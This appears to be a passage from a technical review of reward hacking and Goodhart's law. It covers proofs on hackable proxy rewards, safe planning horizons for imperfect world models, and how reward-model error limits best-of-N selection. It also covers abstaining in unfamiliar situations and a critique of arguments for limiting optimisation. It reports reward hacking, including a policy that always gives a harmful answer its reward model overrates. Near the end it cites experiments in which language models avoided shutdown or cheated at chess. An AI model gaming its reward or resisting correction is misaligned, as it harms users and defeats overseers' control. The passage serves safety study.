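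"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot earns a reward only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cannot choose at random whether to clean a room, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because a result that is worse for the owner never earns the robot a higher reward. If the robot earned a reward only for the attic, the pair would be hackable, because the robot would earn more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values two clean rooms more than one.

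Even the first arrangement fails if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets a proxy reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets nothing, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

The newer theorem needed a different proof because rewards and models affect the return differently. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits, so doubling a reward doubles its contribution. Changing a model, however, changes how often the policy visits other states and actions. Skalse and colleagues relied on the simpler relationship between reward and return. The 2026 proof covers both rewards and models, and gives their theorem as a special case.

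Skalse and colleagues prove that for almost any finite list of policies, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from their statement and shows that the result does not carry over to models in general. In its counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and a third falls in between. Every possible model ranks these three in the same order, so the differently ranking model that the result would require does not exist. This should not worry engineers, because no model could give them the wrong ranking of these policies.

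A guarantee can be useful even if it covers very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. If the reference policy is the arm's logged routine and the best policy scores higher than it under the repaired reward, the best policy cannot be worse than the routine in reality. The guarantee does not cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

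Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts two rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about behaviour that an optimiser would never reach, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and recommend that developers validate policies trained on a learned reward before deploying them.

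### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Small disagreements between a model and reality may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a result with a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if one prefers policy A by more than ε and the other prefers policy B by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predicted probabilities for any state and action. The models are not ε-exploitable as long as

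1/(1 − γ) ≤ H, where H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. H is the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon that the guarantee covers.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

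The proof starts from a known limit on how far a policy's returns in the two models can differ. For an effective horizon h, this limit is

B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If the models each preferred a different policy by more than ε, their disagreements about the two policies' returns would add up to more than 2ε, so at least one would exceed ε. That is impossible when B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

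No better formula is possible without more assumptions. Suppose the arm earns 1 per step until its gripper jams for good. In one model, the left grip never jams and the right grip has a 1% chance of jamming at each step. In the other, the risks are reversed. With γ at 0.99, the grip that never jams earns 100 and the other earns about 50. The left grip is therefore better by almost 50 in one model and worse by almost 50 in the other, even though the two models' predicted probabilities never differ by more than 0.01.

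For most pairs of models, the largest tolerance at which they are still exploitable is below the formula's upper limit. In two small examples from the paper with γ at 0.9, it was 0.66 in one and 4.35 in the other, while the formula's limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

A tolerance of 1 also allows a loss greater than 1. If the learned model prefers the worse policy by only 0.1, the same proof allows a real loss of up to 1.9. Engineers who want to lose at most 1 by trusting the model should set the tolerance to 0.5.

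An epistemic boundary can reduce δ, the model's worst error anywhere the policies can go, by limiting where they can go. If the model's error is at most 0.0001 for familiar motions but reaches 0.01 for unfamiliar ones, keeping the arm to familiar motions extends the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101. The bound covers every policy that stays inside the boundary, so it holds however widely an optimiser searches among them.

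The engineers have to know δ, though, and they can't get it from ensemble disagreement, because all five of the arm's networks could agree about the packer's cardboard tube and be wrong. If they test a grip directly, they need about 30,000 trials without a slip to show with 95% confidence that its chance of slipping is below 0.01%. They would need such evidence for every state and action inside the boundary, or a good reason to think that similar motions behave similarly.

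Choosing from a short list of policies requires a less accurate model than choosing from a continuous set. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.0001, B is about 0.98, so the model correctly ranks any two policies whose real returns differ by more than about 2. If the engineers' five saved policies really earn 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, the model will put them in the right order.

### A small average error can hide a large loss

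The safe horizon depends on the largest error, but developers training a language model usually know only a reward model's average error on a sample of answers. That average can be small even when the error on one answer is very large.

Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The harmful answer is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1. All other answers are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then only 0.01. Yet a policy that maximises the score always gives the harmful answer, which is worth 0.5 less than any other. Best-of-N selection picks the harmful answer about 1% of the time when N is 100 and about 63% of the time when N is 10,000.

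A more cautious algorithm can't fully solve this. In a second possible world, the reward model is right and the rare answer is worth 1. An algorithm that is given only the starting model and the scores has the same information in both worlds, so it must give the rare answer equally often in both. If it always gives that answer, it loses 0.5 in the first world, and if it never does, it loses 0.5 in the second. Giving the rare answer at random half the time limits the expected loss to 0.25 in either world, and no such algorithm can guarantee a smaller expected loss in both.

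That figure equals the general lower limit on loss, ε√C/4, that Huang, Block and colleagues proved, where ε is the root-mean-square error and C measures coverage. Here ε is 0.01 and C is 10,000. They also prove that best-of-N selection can do considerably worse than this limit. For any N, there is a problem on which its loss is roughly proportional to ε√N, so extra computation can make the result worse. Even with the best N, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), which for an error of 0.001 is ten times ε, before constant factors. Their chi-squared method matches the lower limit up to a constant factor, but choosing its strength correctly requires knowing both ε and C.

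In the example, more data can remove the problem if it includes a label on the harmful answer, since that one label is enough to tell the two worlds apart. If developers label random answers from the starting model, they need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including the harmful one. If they label the answers that the optimiser selects, the harmful answer will probably be among the first.

Experiments confirm that average measures of a reward model's quality only loosely predict the result of optimising against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the truth and optimised a language model against each of the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the optimised answers was 0.75 for best-of-N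 selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

Accuracy was a better guide when the test contained the right answers. For reinforcement learning, the reward model's ability to tell the best answers from middling ones mattered most, which makes sense because training moves the language model towards answers near the top. These correlations come from experiments with artificial label noise and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the figures may differ for reward models trained on real human judgements.

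A low average error is much more reassuring if developers keep measuring it in the situations the policy reaches. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) analyses a scheme that retrains its models as the policy changes. It proves that low training error in these models guarantees a good policy, provided that exploration visits the important states.

### When the agent cannot safely find out

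Collecting better data requires somebody who can try the uncertain option or who already knows the answer. The "Heaven or Hell" problem has nobody like that, so the agent can only guess which of two untried actions is wonderful and which is disastrous.

Giving the agent a safe third option helps, but only to a limited extent. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent whose existing policy works in familiar situations. At each step, the agent sees a new situation and either commits, meaning it follows this policy, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations.

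Their first impossibility theorem concerns agents that explore without checking how unfamiliar a situation is. Suppose the chance that a situation lies further than d from the familiar one is 1/d, for every d above 1. Distances between 1 and 2, between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8 and so on each add at least 0.5 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. Let the reward for committing be

1 − L × distance

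An agent that always commits on its first step then has an infinite expected loss, which no later success can offset. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once behave this way.

The theorem shows that the usual defence of exploration, that later gains will make up for early mistakes, depends on a limit to how bad those mistakes can be. It does not show that a real arm's first experiment carries an infinite loss, because an arm can only reach so far and average distances in real workplaces are finite.

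The other theorem shows that caution can fail too. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, L is 1, and every situation lies at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. Committing always earns 1 in one world and −999 in another. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits, because abstaining reveals nothing. If it never commits, it misses out on 1,000 in the first world, and if it commits even once, it loses at least 999 in the second. If the two worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is therefore about 500 or more, whatever it does.

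Liaw and Plaut prove that this regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, so the average regret per step never approaches zero. In their construction, longer runs also have more distant situations, which is deliberately harsh. For any fixed distribution of situations, they give an algorithm whose average regret does approach zero:

1. Draw a ball around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the logarithm of the number of steps in the run. Abstain in any situation clearly outside it.
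2. Divide the ball into small cubes, and record the average reward from committing in each cube.
3. Abstain in a cube if its average reward would still be negative after adding an allowance for noise and for differences within the cube.
4. Otherwise, commit and update the average.

The algorithm is pessimistic outside the ball but optimistic inside it, where it keeps committing until it has enough evidence of harm. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is beneficial in the most familiar situation, but not that it is safe throughout the ball. For a run of a million steps, the radius is about 14, so a single commitment inside the ball could lose around 14L. For a robot arm near a person, the ball would have to be small enough to exclude every situation where committing could cause injury, like the safe sets discussed earlier.

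The algorithm also needs to know L, the noise level and the length of the run. The smoothness assumption fails if the arm's sensors leave out something important. For example, if the camera's features ignore the cardboard tube, two situations at zero distance from each other can have very different outcomes.

The guarantee also takes many steps to become useful. Suppose L plus the variance of the noise is 1 and the bound has no hidden constant. In one dimension, the main term of the bound on average regret is 1.9 per step after a million steps and 0.43 after a billion, while an agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step. In seven dimensions, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10¹⁹⁰ steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound is most meaningful in low dimensions, and suggest that sharing information between neighbouring cubes could improve it.

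### Which limits engineers can remove

The cases of the harmful answer, Heaven or Hell, and the 1,000 distant situations all rely on the same argument. Two possible worlds have produced the same evidence but require different behaviour, so any learner must do badly in at least one of them. A better algorithm or a faster computer cannot remove this limit, because neither supplies evidence. The limit no longer applies if anything distinguishes the two worlds.

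| Limit | What removes or reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An imperfect model misranks some policies | More accurate data makes the losses smaller, and a short list of clearly different policies can avoid them | Some misranked pairs, if policies vary continuously |
| A low average reward error allows a large loss | Labels on the answers that the optimiser selects | Errors that the people labelling also make |
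| One of two untried actions is catastrophic | A mentor, or knowledge from elsewhere | With only a safe fallback, the agent avoids Hell but never reaches Heaven |
| The first experiment may cost too much | A safe fallback, used in unfamiliar situations | The reward lost by abstaining |
| Every situation is far from anything familiar | A mentor, or tests where failure is harmless | With only a safe fallback, the agent loses whatever it could have earned |

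Of these results, only the misranking theorem still holds when the agent has more data, a fallback and a mentor. It is also the least worrying, because engineers can make its losses as small as they like if they keep working at it. The other results allow enormous losses, but engineers can prevent those losses by giving the agent more information or a safe alternative. Guarantees that rely on a mentor hold only if the mentor knows what to do and is available when the agent asks.

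A fallback stops the arm from causing harm it doesn't understand, but the arm may never learn more about unfamiliar motions. A mentor can also show it which of those motions are worth making. Engineers who install only a fallback should therefore expect to lose some performance that no later software update will recover without new evidence.

### Is there a principled limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that results of this kind call for a "principled limit" on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument goes as follows:

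- Training never fully achieves its objective, because data, computing power and the size of the network are all finite.
- The objective never fully captures what the developers want.
- Under strong enough optimisation, such a gap can make further optimisation harmful.
- Nobody can work out in advance where that point lies.
- Capable agents may resist correction, so passing that point may be irreversible.

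The first two steps are sound, apart from a small error. Maier and colleagues split the shortfall in training into three parts and wrongly state that none can be negative. The part due to incomplete optimisation can be, because a network that stops training early can do better on new cases than one that fits its data as closely as possible. The total cannot be negative, so their conclusion still holds. But the existence of a gap does not show that it is large.

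The third step relies on two mathematical papers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that which form occurs depends on how likely very large errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the errors to depend on the true goal. Both papers study what happens as developers raise the score an option must reach to be selected.

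Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal keeps rising with the score if the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are also independent, the goal rises even when the error varies more. For example, if the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 2, options that score above 20 are worth about 4 on average, and those that score above 40 about 8. The correlation between score and goal among the selected options still falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, so a falling correlation does not prove that optimisation has become harmful.

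Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which selecting for high scores brings the goal's average value close to zero. The errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal's value is smallest. With one choice of settings, the goal's value averages 1 before selection but only about 0.0025 among options that score above 20. If equally heavy-tailed errors were independent of the goal, the average would stay at about 1. In this example, a lighter tail makes the average fall faster.

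Developers need to know whether the highest scores go to bad options, and they cannot tell this from the thickness of the tails alone. Maier and colleagues conclude that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, and that this is unlikely for systems meant to satisfy complicated human preferences. The theorems do not support such a simple rule. In the normally distributed example, the error varied more than the goal and optimisation still helped. In the heavy-tailed example, the harm came from the link between error and goal. Light tails do not guarantee safety either, as Kwa and colleagues showed with a reward model whose errors were largest on mediocre answers.

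Maier and colleagues call the harmful outcome a "plausible default" and do not claim to have proven it. Their case is partly an argument from ignorance, since nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can measure how the error is distributed. That is a good reason not to assume that optimisation is safe, but it does not show that harm is the most likely result.

The fourth step is true as stated, but developers do not have to find the breaking point in advance. They can stop at intervals, measure the results independently of the training score, and go back to an earlier version if quality has fallen. Kieto did this with real games. Gao and colleagues used results from weaker selection to predict the effect of much stronger selection, although they used another reward model in place of people.

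This reply works only if the measurements capture what people care about and a bad version does no lasting damage before anyone detects it. Maier and colleagues worry most about cases where neither condition holds. They argue that an agent pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction, so strong optimisation favours those behaviours. They cite experiments in which language models tried to avoid shutdown or cheated at chess, as well as philosophers who dispute that such behaviour is inevitable. This claim about agents is separate from the theorems about Goodhart's law, which do not involve agents. If it is right, waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a mistake, for the same reason that the packing arm should not test an untried motion beside the packer's head.

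Even then, the argument does not establish where the limit should be. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size. But nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough without knowing where the breaking point is. A smaller model might also understand its instructions less well, which would widen the gap between what it does and what people want.

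The other results in this section do give numerical limits. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 and developers will accept an average error of at most 0.2 on the new model's answers, they should keep C at or below 16. If a learned model's worst error is 0.01 and the tolerance is 1, engineers should plan with an effective horizon of at most 11 steps. These are principled limits on optimisation, and they loosen as the evidence improves, but they cover only the errors that somebody has measured. If the people who labelled the answers never considered whether a program deletes the user's files, the true error is larger than 0.05, and keeping C at or below 16 no longer guarantees an average error of at most 0.2.
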